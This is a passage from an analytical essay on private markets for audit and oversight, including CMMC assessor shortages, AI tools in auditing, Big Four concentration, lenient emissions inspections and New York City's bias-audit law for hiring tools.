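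The Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Under its middle level, many contractors would be legally required to hire and pay a private assessment firm every three years to check that they meet 110 security requirements. These outside assessments were due to be phased into defence contracts from 10 November 2026, after a year in which contractors mainly assessed themselves.

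In December 2025, there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors, according to the GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had not worked out how it would respond to a shortage. Officials said the matter was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement when necessary. The GAO replied that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

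Supply then grew quickly. By August 2026, there were more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits the firms. The number of assessors had risen by over 70% in eight months. But to lead an assessment, a person needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing. The programme was mostly drawing on people whom other employers had already trained, so supply can grow this quickly only until that pool runs low.

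In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the requirement for outside cybersecurity assessments and ordered a 60-day review, mainly because of the burden on small businesses, according to CSIS. The Pentagon estimated that a first assessment would cost a small company about \$102,000, with about \$31,000 going to the assessment firm and the rest covering the company's own time and preparation. The Small Business Administration put the total cost, including security improvements, at up to \$594,000. An official account, Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, also emphasises cost, but *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also cited a shortage of assessors.

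Summit 7's *Are There Really Too Few CMMC Assessors* (2026) disputes that there was a shortage of assessors. Summit 7, which sells compliance services to contractors, assumes that only half of the certified assessors are active and that each team completes two assessments a month. On these assumptions, assessors could have issued 433 certificates in July 2026, but they issued 207. The company concludes that the real problem is contractors who are not ready to be assessed.

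The conclusion depends heavily on a guess that each active team can complete two assessments a month. If each completed one, capacity would be about 216, and assessors would have been almost fully booked in July. They can evidently complete more than that, since they issued 279 certificates in June, according to Summit 7's *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren’t Ready* (2026). So there was some spare capacity in July, but perhaps much less than Summit 7 thinks.

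Waiting times are also inconclusive. Around May 2026, the assessment firm Redspin told ExecutiveGov that its next available slot was around November, about six months away. But Redspin disputed that waits are long, saying that earlier slots often open up.

Summit 7's point about timing is stronger. The Pentagon expected only 517 certificates in the programme's first year. The total rose from 575 in November 2025 to 1,924 in July 2026, so assessors issued more than twice the expected number in well under a year. But the Pentagon also expected contractors to eventually need 16,610 assessments a year. July's rate would produce about 2,500, and even Summit 7's estimate of capacity is only about 5,200. There were probably enough assessors for the contractors who were ready in the summer of 2026, but far too few for the programme in its final form.

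Summit 7 estimates that the full programme would need about 3,500 assessors and that the field would reach this number by the end of 2027 if it kept growing at the same rate. The Cyber AB expected to have enough by the end of 2028. Both organisations assumed that the easy growth of the first months would continue, but the pool of experienced people would shrink as firms recruited from it.

Some obstacles had nothing to do with training. Every assessor must pass a government background check that takes several months, which the Cyber AB describes as a bottleneck. The rules also require at least three assessors for each assessment. If two were enough, 1,100 assessors could form 550 teams instead of about 367. The Cyber AB wants both rules relaxed. It would benefit from a larger programme, but contractors' own employees do handle the same sensitive information without such a check.

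Growth also put pressure on quality control. In January 2025, the DoD Inspector General (2025) reported that the Cyber AB had authorised 11 assessment firms without adequately verifying that any of them had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead available. The firms may still have been competent, and officials had properly checked ten of the twelve requirements. But a regulator that needs more reviewers quickly will be tempted to approve them without checking closely.

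The suspension may do more harm to supply than any of this. Summit 7 was already hearing in August that assessment firms were laying people off, and the Cyber AB warned that these firms could not survive another long interruption. The programme had already gone through a three-year pause while the government rewrote its rules. During the current suspension, contractors go back to assessing themselves, with some government checks, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). More than half of the contractors and others who responded to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the suspension. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that by late October the task force in charge of the review had outlined several short- and medium-term reforms.

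In the earlier example, a firm whose trainees did useful routine work spent 40 on training and expected to gain 75. If there is an even chance that the government will cancel the mandate before the firm has earned its money back, and the reviewer's skill has no other use, the expected gain falls to 37.5 and the firm does not train. Cybersecurity skills have other uses, so the effect is milder there. But officials in Brussels and at the Pentagon both responded to trouble with supply or cost by postponing the requirements that created demand, and a company deciding whether to train AI auditors for a new law would have good reason to take that risk into account.

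### Letting AI do the reviewing

The supply of qualified human reviewers may not matter if AI can review automated decisions itself. Software does not need five years of experience, and a firm can run a thousand copies of it the day after a law passes. We should take this possibility seriously because AI already does much harder things than checking an audit file.

Auditors were already using AI in the 2010s, long before language models could read contracts. Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and Fedyk studied this in 2022 using the résumés of more than 300,000 people who had worked at 36 large US audit firms. Firms that invested more in AI later had fewer clients who needed to correct their accounts. Those firms also ended up with fewer accountants, but only after about three years. So AI seems to have improved audits while reducing the number of auditors.

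Since then, the tools have become central to auditing. EY (2025) announced that it was building AI into its worldwide audit software as part of a \$1 billion investment. In a field study of accounting at smaller businesses, Choi and Xie (2025) found that accountants who used generative AI finished their monthly books about a week earlier. The accounting firm RSM is adopting AI that tests companies' internal controls so that its auditors can do less testing by hand (Bramwell, 2026). Loupe (2026) reports that 90% of companies' internal audit departments now use AI.

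AI has also begun to review the work of other reviewers. In November 2026, the software company Caseware launched an agent that checks audit files for missing information and inconsistencies. It is meant to save three to four hours per audit and leaves all decisions to the auditors, according to *Caseware launches engagement review agent for auditors* (Bacudo, 2026). Another product lets a manager assign and review the work of AI agents in the same way as that of human staff, according to *AuditFile Launches Agentic AI Orchestrator Suite* (O'Bannon, 2026).

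Companies periodically hire outsiders to assess their internal audit departments. In September 2026, the consulting firm Cherry Hill Advisory began offering these assessments by a team made up mostly of AI agents, according to *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs* (Gaetano, 2026). Five weeks earlier, the firm had launched other AI-assisted services in which experienced professionals were to interpret the results and technology was "not a replacement for professional expertise" (Cherry Hill Advisory, 2026). The two offerings may well be compatible, but the balance between people and software is shifting.

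It is hard to know how good these products are, because nearly all of the information comes from the companies that make or use them. The audit firms may not know either. In 2025 the FRC looked at AI and other automated tools in the six largest firms and found that the firms were not formally measuring how the tools affected audit quality. They tested tools before allowing staff to use them, but afterwards mostly tracked how many staff used them.

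Whether AI relieves the shortage depends on whose time it saves. Suppose a review takes 80 hours of junior work and 20 hours of senior work. A firm with 1,000 senior hours available can do 50 reviews. The firm then buys a tool that does all the junior work, but a senior reviewer has to spend 10 extra hours per review checking its output. The total human time per review falls from 100 hours to 30, but all 30 are senior hours, so the firm can do only 33 reviews.

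A better tool reverses the result. If it saves seniors 10 of their 20 hours and they need only 2 hours to check its work, each review takes 12 senior hours and the firm can do 83 reviews. The products of 2026 probably range from one case to the other. Caseware's agent is aimed at the review stage, where seniors spend their time, so saving even three or four senior hours per audit may be worth more than saving a larger number of junior hours.

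Rules can keep people in the process even when the tool is good enough to work without them. The Cyber AB welcomes AI in cybersecurity assessments but notes that the international standards it follows do not allow AI to be the sole authority for issuing a certificate. The accounting firm Cherry Bekaert, which has introduced AI agents across its audits, also promises "full human oversight". If a qualified person has to take responsibility for every report, the supply of such people limits the number of reports. Each person could sign more reports by only glancing at them, but the firm would then be selling very little real oversight.

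Testing the tool itself would be a more efficient use of scarce experts. They could plant faults in a few hundred old loan models, mix these with sound ones, and count how many faults the tool catches and how often it raises a false alarm. If it did better than good human reviewers on cases it had never seen, a small group of experts could justify its use in thousands of reviews. The demand for experts would then no longer rise in step with the number of automated decisions, which would answer the commons argument, perhaps better than any other reply available.

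Such a test works only for faults that somebody can define and plant. Suppose the tool catches 98% of planted errors in loan calculations but accepts a lender's weak excuse for refusing applicants from one region. The test would miss this failure if the experts who designed it hadn't thought of that excuse. Someone also has to repeat the test when the tool, the lender's model or the economy changes. This work requires the same experienced people whom Lovett expects to become scarce.

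The number of experts needed could still fall faster than the number available. Ten people who test tools for the whole industry might replace a thousand who review individual models, and the industry could pay those ten very well. But somebody would have to train their successors, and no single audit firm would have much reason to pay for that.

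## What happens when a few firms hold most of the expertise

The fifth premise of the market argument is that the market would survive the failure of a seller, which requires that clients have other sellers to choose from. In financial auditing, large companies have very few.

The Big Four audit about 90% of "large accelerated filers", the SEC's category for the largest listed companies in the United States, according to Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026). In Britain in 2024, they audited 87% of the companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large London-listed companies, and earned 98% of the fees, according to the Financial Reporting Council's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025). Twenty-nine FTSE 350 companies changed auditor that year, all from one Big Four firm to another.

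Smaller firms have done better lower down the market. Their share of audits of "public interest entities", a wider group that includes unlisted banks and insurers, rose from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024. But these were mostly small audits that brought in only 9% of the fees.

### Why large audits go to so few firms

Until 1987 there were eight large international audit firms. Most of the concentration since then came from mergers, which left five firms by 1998. Andersen's collapse in 2002 reduced the number to four.

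The Competition and Markets Authority's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) looked at why smaller firms had not filled the gap in Britain. A company with subsidiaries in forty countries wants auditors in all of them, and smaller firms have smaller international networks. A firm also needs expensive software and experienced specialists before it can take on its first complex client, and it has to pay for bids that fail. Smaller firms won about 10% of the FTSE 350 contracts they bid for, while the Big Four won about 30%. If a serious bid costs £300,000, a smaller firm spends £3 million on bids for every contract it wins, and a Big Four firm spends £1 million.

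Reputation makes this worse. Companies often rejected smaller firms for lack of experience with similar clients, which those firms could only get by winning such clients. When the pub company JD Wetherspoon decided to replace PwC with Grant Thornton, an adviser suggested writing to its ten largest shareholders to explain the choice. None replied, so the worry that shareholders would object was exaggerated, at least in this case.

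Large audits also carry large legal risks. In 2002 the insurer Equitable Life sued EY for more than £2 billion, more than EY's insurance could have covered. EY found it very hard to recruit partners until Equitable Life dropped the claim in 2005, and a smaller firm might not have lasted that long. Fines can also take a larger share of a smaller firm's fees. The CMA found that recent fines on the Big Four came to between 0.4% and 1.2% of their annual audit fees in Britain, but Grant Thornton paid 1.8% and 2.5% for breaking independence rules in two cases where nobody suggested the audit itself was bad.

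KPMG told the CMA that the Big Four gained their position by competing on quality. Some evidence supports this. Inspectors find more problems in smaller firms' audits, and American studies cited by the CMA found that the Big Four were more likely to warn that a distressed client might fail, and made fewer mistakes with these warnings. A company can have good reasons to choose one of the four even if it would be better off with more firms to choose from.

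### From four firms to one

Rules that protect auditor independence reduce the choice further. Suppose a British bank has used the same auditor for 20 years and must now switch, because the rules limit how long an auditor can keep such a client. The second of the four firms gives the bank tax advice, which an auditor may not sell to a client of this kind. The third already audits the bank's main competitor and doesn't want to depend more on banking, so the bank has only one firm left to choose from.

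The bank could end the tax contract early enough for the second firm to bid, or it could invite a smaller firm. The third firm could also reverse its refusal, which is a business decision. The bank needs one of these to happen because its audit committee, the group of directors that runs the selection, must legally present at least two candidates to the board.

The CMA found milder versions of this problem. Fewer than three firms bid in about 25% of 250 recent contests for FTSE 350 audits, though this may be an overestimate because some firms left bids out of their records. One company invited five firms and three declined, saying they could not confirm their independence. When Big Four firms declined an invitation, their most common reason (about 57% of the time) was that they sold the company other services. But most of the audit committees the CMA asked were content with their choice,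 and several chairs thought three bidders were plenty.

Stricter limits on consulting remove one reason for an auditor to go easy on a client, but they also leave fewer firms that could replace that auditor.

### Whether clients punish a bad auditor

Having fewer competitors changes DeAngelo's calculation of when an auditor gains by hiding a problem. In the earlier example, an auditor stood to lose 16 million by reporting a problem, and 200 million in lawsuits and lost business if it was caught staying silent. If 150 million of that 200 million is lost business, but the clients who provide two-thirds of that business have no other auditor to switch to, getting caught costs only 100 million. The auditor then gains by staying silent whenever the chance of being caught is below 16%, instead of 8%.

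However, a client that wants a lenient report also has fewer other auditors to choose from. If the chance that it will leave is only 50%, the expected cost of reporting halves and the threshold falls back to 8%. So concentration makes it harder for readers to punish a lenient auditor and harder for clients to punish a strict one. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

KPMG's record in Britain suggests that readers of audit reports did little to punish poor work. In each of the three years to 2018, inspectors gave good marks to between 50% and 65% of KPMG's FTSE 350 audits, compared with roughly 80% to 90% at each of the other three firms. KPMG's share of FTSE 350 audit fees had been about 20% since 2011, and in 2018 it rose to 25%. The CMA thought a firm with such results would have been much more likely to lose business if clients had had more choice.

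KPMG's share of public interest audits fell from 17% in 2020 to 11% in 2024, according to the Financial Reporting Council. PwC's share also fell by six percentage points, so the main cause was probably the growth of smaller firms.

### After Andersen

In one sense, the audit market coped with the loss of Andersen in 2002. The firm's clients found new auditors, and its former staff could take their skills to other firms. An audit firm's expertise is mostly in its people, who remain available after it closes.

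The lasting damage was to competition. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

If five firms each have 20% of the market, the index is $5\times20^2 = 2{,}000$. If one disappears and the others divide its clients equally, the index rises to $4\times25^2 = 2{,}500$. CorpWatch's *KPMG Partners Lucked Out* reports that Emilie Feldman, then a doctoral student at Harvard, calculated the real increase at about 455 points. She said that under the relevant competition guidelines, an increase of more than 50 points would have been too much for a merger. The authorities would therefore probably not have let the four surviving firms buy the business they gained for free.

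Another failure would be harder to absorb. Deloitte told the CMA that losing one of the Big Four could be catastrophic for the market. The CMA doubted that a market of three large firms could last, since rotation and conflicts of interest would leave some companies with no choice of auditor. It was also unsure that smaller firms could take over many large audits at short notice. Merger law might not apply if partners and clients moved to the remaining three firms one by one. PwC was less worried, noting that a new member of its international network had entered the Japanese market after the previous one failed.

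### The KPMG settlement

Three years after Andersen's collapse, American prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy. From 1996 to 2003 its tax department had sold wealthy clients illegal tax shelters that created at least \$11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least \$2.5 billion in tax. KPMG admitted criminal wrongdoing, and the government agreed to postpone the prosecution and to drop the charge if the firm met certain conditions.

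Under the terms set out in the IRS's *KPMG to Pay \$456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005), KPMG paid \$100 million in civil fines, \$128 million to give up its fees and \$228 million for taxes the government could no longer collect because the firm had delayed handing over documents. KPMG also closed two parts of its tax practice and accepted an outside monitor for three years. Prosecutors also charged nine people, including six former KPMG partners. A court dismissed the charge against the firm in January 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

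Many commentators thought that the government had spared KPMG because it could not risk losing another large audit firm. The column that CorpWatch republished said so bluntly and estimated that the penalty cost KPMG's partners less than a year's profit. Allan Koltin, a consultant to accounting firms, told Compliance Week that the government had "no choice but to keep four firms in business." A report in The Royal Gazette at the time listed clients' choice of auditor and thousands of jobs among the things an indictment could damage.

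The official explanation was broader. In Gonzales (2005), *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, the attorney general says that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even affect the national economy, but he does not mention the number of audit firms. His remarks are compatible with the popular reading, but he could have said the same about a large employer in any industry.

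Prosecutors were making similar deals with companies in other industries. Colleen Cunningham's *Deferred prosecution agreements raise concerns* traces the trend to January 2003, more than two years before the KPMG deal. The CFO's *Too big to fall?* lists Bristol-Myers Squibb, America Online and Monsanto among the other recipients, none of which was one of the last four sellers of something the law requires. KPMG had also cooperated and replaced some staff. In addition, the Supreme Court had just overturned Andersen's conviction, reminding prosecutors that they could lose a complicated accounting case at trial.

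Prosecutors very probably wanted to avoid destroying KPMG, as the Los Angeles Times (2005) reported shortly before the deal. It is much less clear that the small number of audit firms was the decisive reason, since concern for KPMG's employees would also have been a reason to spare the firm. No official statement or document discussed here establishes which reason was decisive.

The prosecutors' true motive may not matter much for the remaining firms' incentives. In *Too Big to Fail*, Lawrence Cunningham (2006) warns of moral hazard, or taking more risks because someone else will bear part of the loss. If audit firms believe the government won't let them fail, they have less reason to be careful, even if the belief is wrong. He proposes that companies buy insurance on their financial statements, so that the government could let a bad audit firm fail without disrupting the financial system.

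British regulators have denied feeling constrained, and the CMA found no evidence that the FRC had reduced a fine for fear of bankrupting an audit firm. But the FRC's fines were below 0.5% of a firm's annual British revenue, far too small to bankrupt one. Regulators can also choose a punishment between a small fine and a fatal indictment, as Germany did with its two-year ban on EY after Wirecard. If a ban covers only new clients, the firm loses business, but its existing clients don't all need a new auditor at once.

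### What more competition did to car inspections

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) gives a reason to hesitate before adding more sellers, even if sellers are hard to punish when there are few of them. The evidence comes from car emissions tests in New York State, where private garages do the testing and the state fixes the price. A driver whose car fails must pay for repairs or try again at another garage.

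Drivers choose the garage that tests their car's emissions, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say. The garage charges only about \$27 for the test around New York City and \$11 elsewhere, but a satisfied driver may spend thousands of dollars there on servicing. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 garages and other testing sites. For each site they counted the competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Each additional competitor was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. Since 7% of cars normally fail, this is equivalent to about one in a hundred failing cars passing instead. The estimate rose to 0.09 points after allowing for each car's age, mileage, make and model, and for the neighbourhood.

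Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so something else about busy areas could explain the result. Bennett and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

Some sites test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars or a telephone company's vans. They cannot lose customers to a competitor, and their pass rates did not rise when there were more garages nearby. This makes it less likely that other garages in busy areas have higher pass rates because they have better equipment or learn tricks from their neighbours.

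The other check compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car has finished checking itself. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two indicators unset, and cars from 2001 onwards with only one, so this was much easier to do on the older cars. An extra competitor raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on newer ones. Honest differences in service are unlikely to explain such a sharp change at the 2001 model year.

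New garages responded most strongly to competition. They passed slightly fewer cars than established garages when they had no competitors nearby, but their pass rate rose about four times as fast with each competitor. They needed customers and could not attract them with a lower price. This suggests that newcomers may not raise standards in a review market.

Garages without close competitors may still pass cars fraudulently. Earlier studies, mostly of an older and easier test, estimated that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, whereas one more competitor changes the result for only about 1% of failing cars. But the garages with no competitor within two blocks usually had some a short drive away, so the study cannot show how a true monopoly would behave.

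*Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) used 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015 and also found that stations facing more competition were more lenient, even though the Swedish market was designed to reduce the temptation to cheat. More competition need not have this effect. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) uses a theoretical model to show that a market with many small firms can resist misconduct if new competition leads firms to specialise, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response in those who would commit it.

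### The British plan for more auditors

The CMA reached nearly the opposite conclusion about audit six years after the New York study. It wanted most FTSE 350 companies to hire two auditors, at least one from outside the Big Four, to share the work and sign the report together. Smaller firms would gain experience with large clients and could later compete for whole audits. The largest and most complex companies would be exempt at first.

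Several audit firms objected that there was little direct evidence that competition improves audits. The CMA accepted that research on this was limited, but argued that competition should help if audit committees choose on quality and a regulator enforces minimum standards. It therefore also recommended closer supervision of the committees.

So the disagreement with the New York study is smaller than it looks. Competition gives sellers a stronger reason to provide whatever their customers reward, and drivers reward a pass. An audit committee is supposed to act for shareholders, who want accurate accounts, so it may reward a strict auditor if it takes that duty seriously. But the directors on the committee also work with the managers whose figures the auditor checks, so their interests differ somewhat from those of the shareholders.

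The government consulted on the plan in July 2019, but compulsory joint audits have not become law. In December 2025 the FRC still had no specific powers over competition. Smaller firms more than doubled their share of FTSE 350 audits anyway, from 6% in 2020 to 13% in 2024, though they earned only 2% of the fees.

The FRC has since tried a gentler approach. Smaller firms that commit to improving their quality management may face fewer formal inspections in 2026 and 2027, to help them grow. The FRC is therefore accepting less scrutiny of the weaker firms in the hope of more competition later. This may be a sensible trade-off if the firms improve.

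### Shopping for the one lenient reviewer

More sellers can help a dishonest client even if competition corrupts nobody. Suppose each review firm has a 5% chance of being willing to approve a bad model, independently of the others. A client that keeps asking will find at least one such firm with probability

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

where $n$ is the number of firms. With four firms the chance is about 19%, with 20 it is 64%, and with 50 it is 92%. The average firm is equally honest in all three markets. The sum assumes that the client can ask every firm without anyone finding out about the refusals, so a public record of them would make shopping much harder.

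In US medical research, an ethics board must approve most drug trials and many other studies on people before they begin. Universities and hospitals run most of these boards, but some are businesses, and the company sponsoring a trial can choose one and pay it. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office described an undercover test of this market. It invented a device company and a study of a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens, and it submitted the study to three boards. Two rejected it as unsafe. The third approved it and described the gel in its records as "probably very safe".

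Three boards are too few to show how common such approvals were, but a sponsor needs approval from only one. The exposure led Coast IRB, the board that approved the study, to announce within weeks that it would close. Sponsors could take their work to plenty of other boards, so nobody had to worry that its closure would disrupt medical research. KPMG, by contrast, stayed in business despite bad inspection results.

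This market has since become more concentrated. In 2023 the GAO reported that mergers and private equity investment had changed the industry, and that commercial boards handled 48% of reviews of experimental drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. A large board that failed the same test today would be harder to close, because many more trials would depend on it. The GAO also found that the Food and Drug Administration inspected an average of 133 of the roughly 2,300 boards each year, and that federal agencies had not worked out how to judge whether boards protect the people in trials.

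A private market for audit and review therefore has problems whether there are few sellers or many. If there are few, clients and regulators find it hard to punish a bad one because they cannot do without it. If there are many, a bad seller is easy to replace, but sellers may compete by being lenient, and a client with something to hide has more of them to try. A number in between may work tolerably well, but Bennett and colleagues estimate that the first competitor increases leniency the most, so even a little competition can make sellers more lenient.

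Our lender will probably have few reviewers to choose from, since only a small number of organisations can evaluate advanced AI. It would also have less time to replace a reviewer than a listed company has to replace an auditor. The company publishes audited accounts once a year and can usually manage a few months between auditors. The lender's model decides applications every day, and the lender has dismissed the people who could have taken over in the meantime.

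## Audits bought by companies that use AI

Employers, lenders and online platforms can already buy outside checks on the decisions they automate. Some do so because a law requires it, and others because a customer asks. The amount they buy in each case tests the market argument's first premise, that those who need oversight will pay for enough of it.

### What is on sale

The product closest to what our lender needs is a bias audit, which compares how an automated system treats different groups of people. For example, BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025), a report posted on the website of the bank Standard Chartered, contains a letter of assurance, a summary, conclusions and findings. The audited company must ensure that its bias tests meet the stated criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on the company's statements about those tests. According to the letter,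 there are no generally accepted standards for auditing algorithms. BABL AI's *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* says that the firm works under ISAE 3000, a general standard that accountants use for assurance, and trains and certifies its own auditors.

A company can also get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certifier checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and kept records. It can issue the certificate without testing whether any particular model treats people fairly.

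Technology companies have long bought SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines their controls over security and similar matters, because business customers ask for them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new version for AI agents. The American accountants' institute AICPA and the company AIUC now combine a SOC 2 examination with a certificate that requires quarterly technical tests of the agents. Quarterly testing is useful because a developer may replace the model behind an agent several times a year, which would soon make an annual report out of date.

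AIUC also links its tests to insurance for AI agents. The insurer has a reason to want strict tests, but only for losses the policy covers, and it may not cover a rejected applicant's losses.

Desai, whose firm sells assurance, warns that a developer can hire an evaluator for a very narrow examination and that customers may then mistake a good result for a general endorsement. She also doubts that evaluators are objective when they examine controls they helped design.

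### Britain's voluntary market

The best figures on the size of this market come from Britain. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the government's technology department (DSIT), counts more than 524 companies selling AI assurance. In 2024 they added about £1.01 billion to the economy, or roughly £1.9 million each. Independent firms that check other companies' systems make up a relatively small part of this industry.

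The roadmap also predicts the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the government removes barriers to AI adoption. That would take growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. An earlier UK government study estimated that the market could exceed £6.53 billion in the same year, so these forecasts evidently depend heavily on their assumptions.

The same study found that demand was lower than it could have been because many buyers did not understand the risks of AI, the rules that applied to them or what assurance could do. Most of these buyers face no rule like the one that requires British nuclear operators to remain competent customers.

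Sellers also face difficulties, which ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* lists as quality, skills, access to information and the pace of change in AI. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the UK's accreditation body has not accredited the existing certificates for AI assurance, so a buyer has no official way to tell a good certificate from a bad one. Firms struggle to find people who know machine learning as well as law, ethics, data governance and technical standards. An auditor can do little if the client, or the vendor that supplied the client's model, withholds necessary information.

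The UK government promised to convene a consortium that would work towards a profession of AI assurance, develop a skills framework, and set up a fund for new methods. The consortium would also decide what information auditors need, and consider official guidelines on sharing information or technical ways of giving auditors access to AI systems, according to the law firm Wiggin (2025). Keir Starmer's government made these promises but left office in 2026, so it is up to its successor to keep them.

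Companies buy some assurance even without a legal mandate, especially when a business customer can refuse to sign a contract until it sees a report. This resembles the voluntary financial audits that banks and investors encouraged. Job applicants and borrowers don't have this leverage over the company.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City tried to create demand for audits on job applicants' behalf. Its Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers in the city that use an automated tool to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must hire an independent auditor to examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results on their websites, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

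The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the tool selects}}{\text{share of the most-selected group that the tool selects}}$$

If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group with a score above the median. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply with the law.

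For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year searching for audit reports. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, and only about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies had one.

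### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Nobody outside an employer can tell whether it has broken Local Law 144, so these numbers don't prove the widespread violations they seem to show. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Two shops could rent the same model from the same vendor, and only one would need an audit. The first needs one because it interviews whichever applicants the model ranks highest. The second is exempt because it gives the model's score a weight of 30% and a recruiter's rating a weight of 40%. Yet using the model may lead both shops to reject much the same people. The second shop may even have lowered the weight of the model's score from 45% to avoid the cost of an audit, and applicants would have no way of knowing.

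Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might think its tool is exempt, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It may also have sent its notices by email, posted its report in an obscure part of its website, or completed an audit and kept the result private. Only some of these would be violations. The study found that 18 employers had posted audits, but it could not estimate how many of the other 373 should have done so.

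If a similar law covered loans, our lender would clearly need an audit, because its model decides nearly every application by itself. But a law like this can reward a company for pretending that people are in charge. The lender could try to avoid the audit by rehiring one loan officer, giving her opinion slightly more weight on paper, and having her agree with the model hundreds of times a day.

Employers also have a legal reason not to publish an audit, because a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that lawyers may consider it less risky for an employer to post nothing than to publish evidence of bias.

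Suppose an audit costs \$20,000 and publishing it adds an expected \$30,000 in legal costs. The maximum fine under Local Law 144 is \$1,500 per violation per day, or about \$547,500 for a single violation lasting a year. Complying is then cheaper only if the employer has more than about a 9% chance of paying that fine. The threshold could be much lower, because the law does not specify whether each tool, each job advertisement or each applicant counts as a separate violation. However, the way violations are counted makes no difference if the city never checks for them.

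### What the posted audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues recount that the earlier study by Wright's team found 13 different reports posted by employers, containing 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with worse results had good reason to keep them private, so the published ratios may not be typical.

Missing data can also change a result. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.9 for women. The auditor leaves out another 200 applicants who did not state their sex. If the tool selected 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women in that group, the true rates are 52% for men and 40% for women, and the ratio falls to 0.77. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for people with missing data, they found that many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8. They also criticise audits that combined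 data without explaining how, or used test data in a questionable way.

Even a complete audit of this kind can miss a lot. *Applied and Filtered*, an August 2026 study of Barcelona's public employment agency, compared a simple check of overall results with an examination of the whole hiring process. Women were 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93. The study concludes that an audit limited to these totals, like those in New York, would have found no discrimination. The fuller examination found five disparities. In shortlisting, the ratio was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.758 for full-time jobs, and 15 of 20 sectors had persistent salary gaps between men and women. The comparison with New York is only approximate, because New York's law never applied to this agency and the audits it requires also cover race.

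Simple audits are at least easy to supply. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to automate the tests that Local Law 144 requires. So a shortage of reviewers need not hold back this market. But the software only makes the required calculation cheaper, and that calculation would have missed the faults in Barcelona.

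### How the city looked for violations

New York City relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants seldom know whether a tool has rejected them. The State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed two years of enforcement and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department that enforces the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer instead.

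The department checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including possible problems with auditors' independence and the data they used. All 32 came from researchers' lists of companies that had published audits, so the department reviewed only employers that had at least tried to comply, not those that had posted nothing.

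Wright and colleagues had thought the department had no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it did. The department replied that it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. The second reason is not very convincing, since the department had barely looked for violations. According to Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

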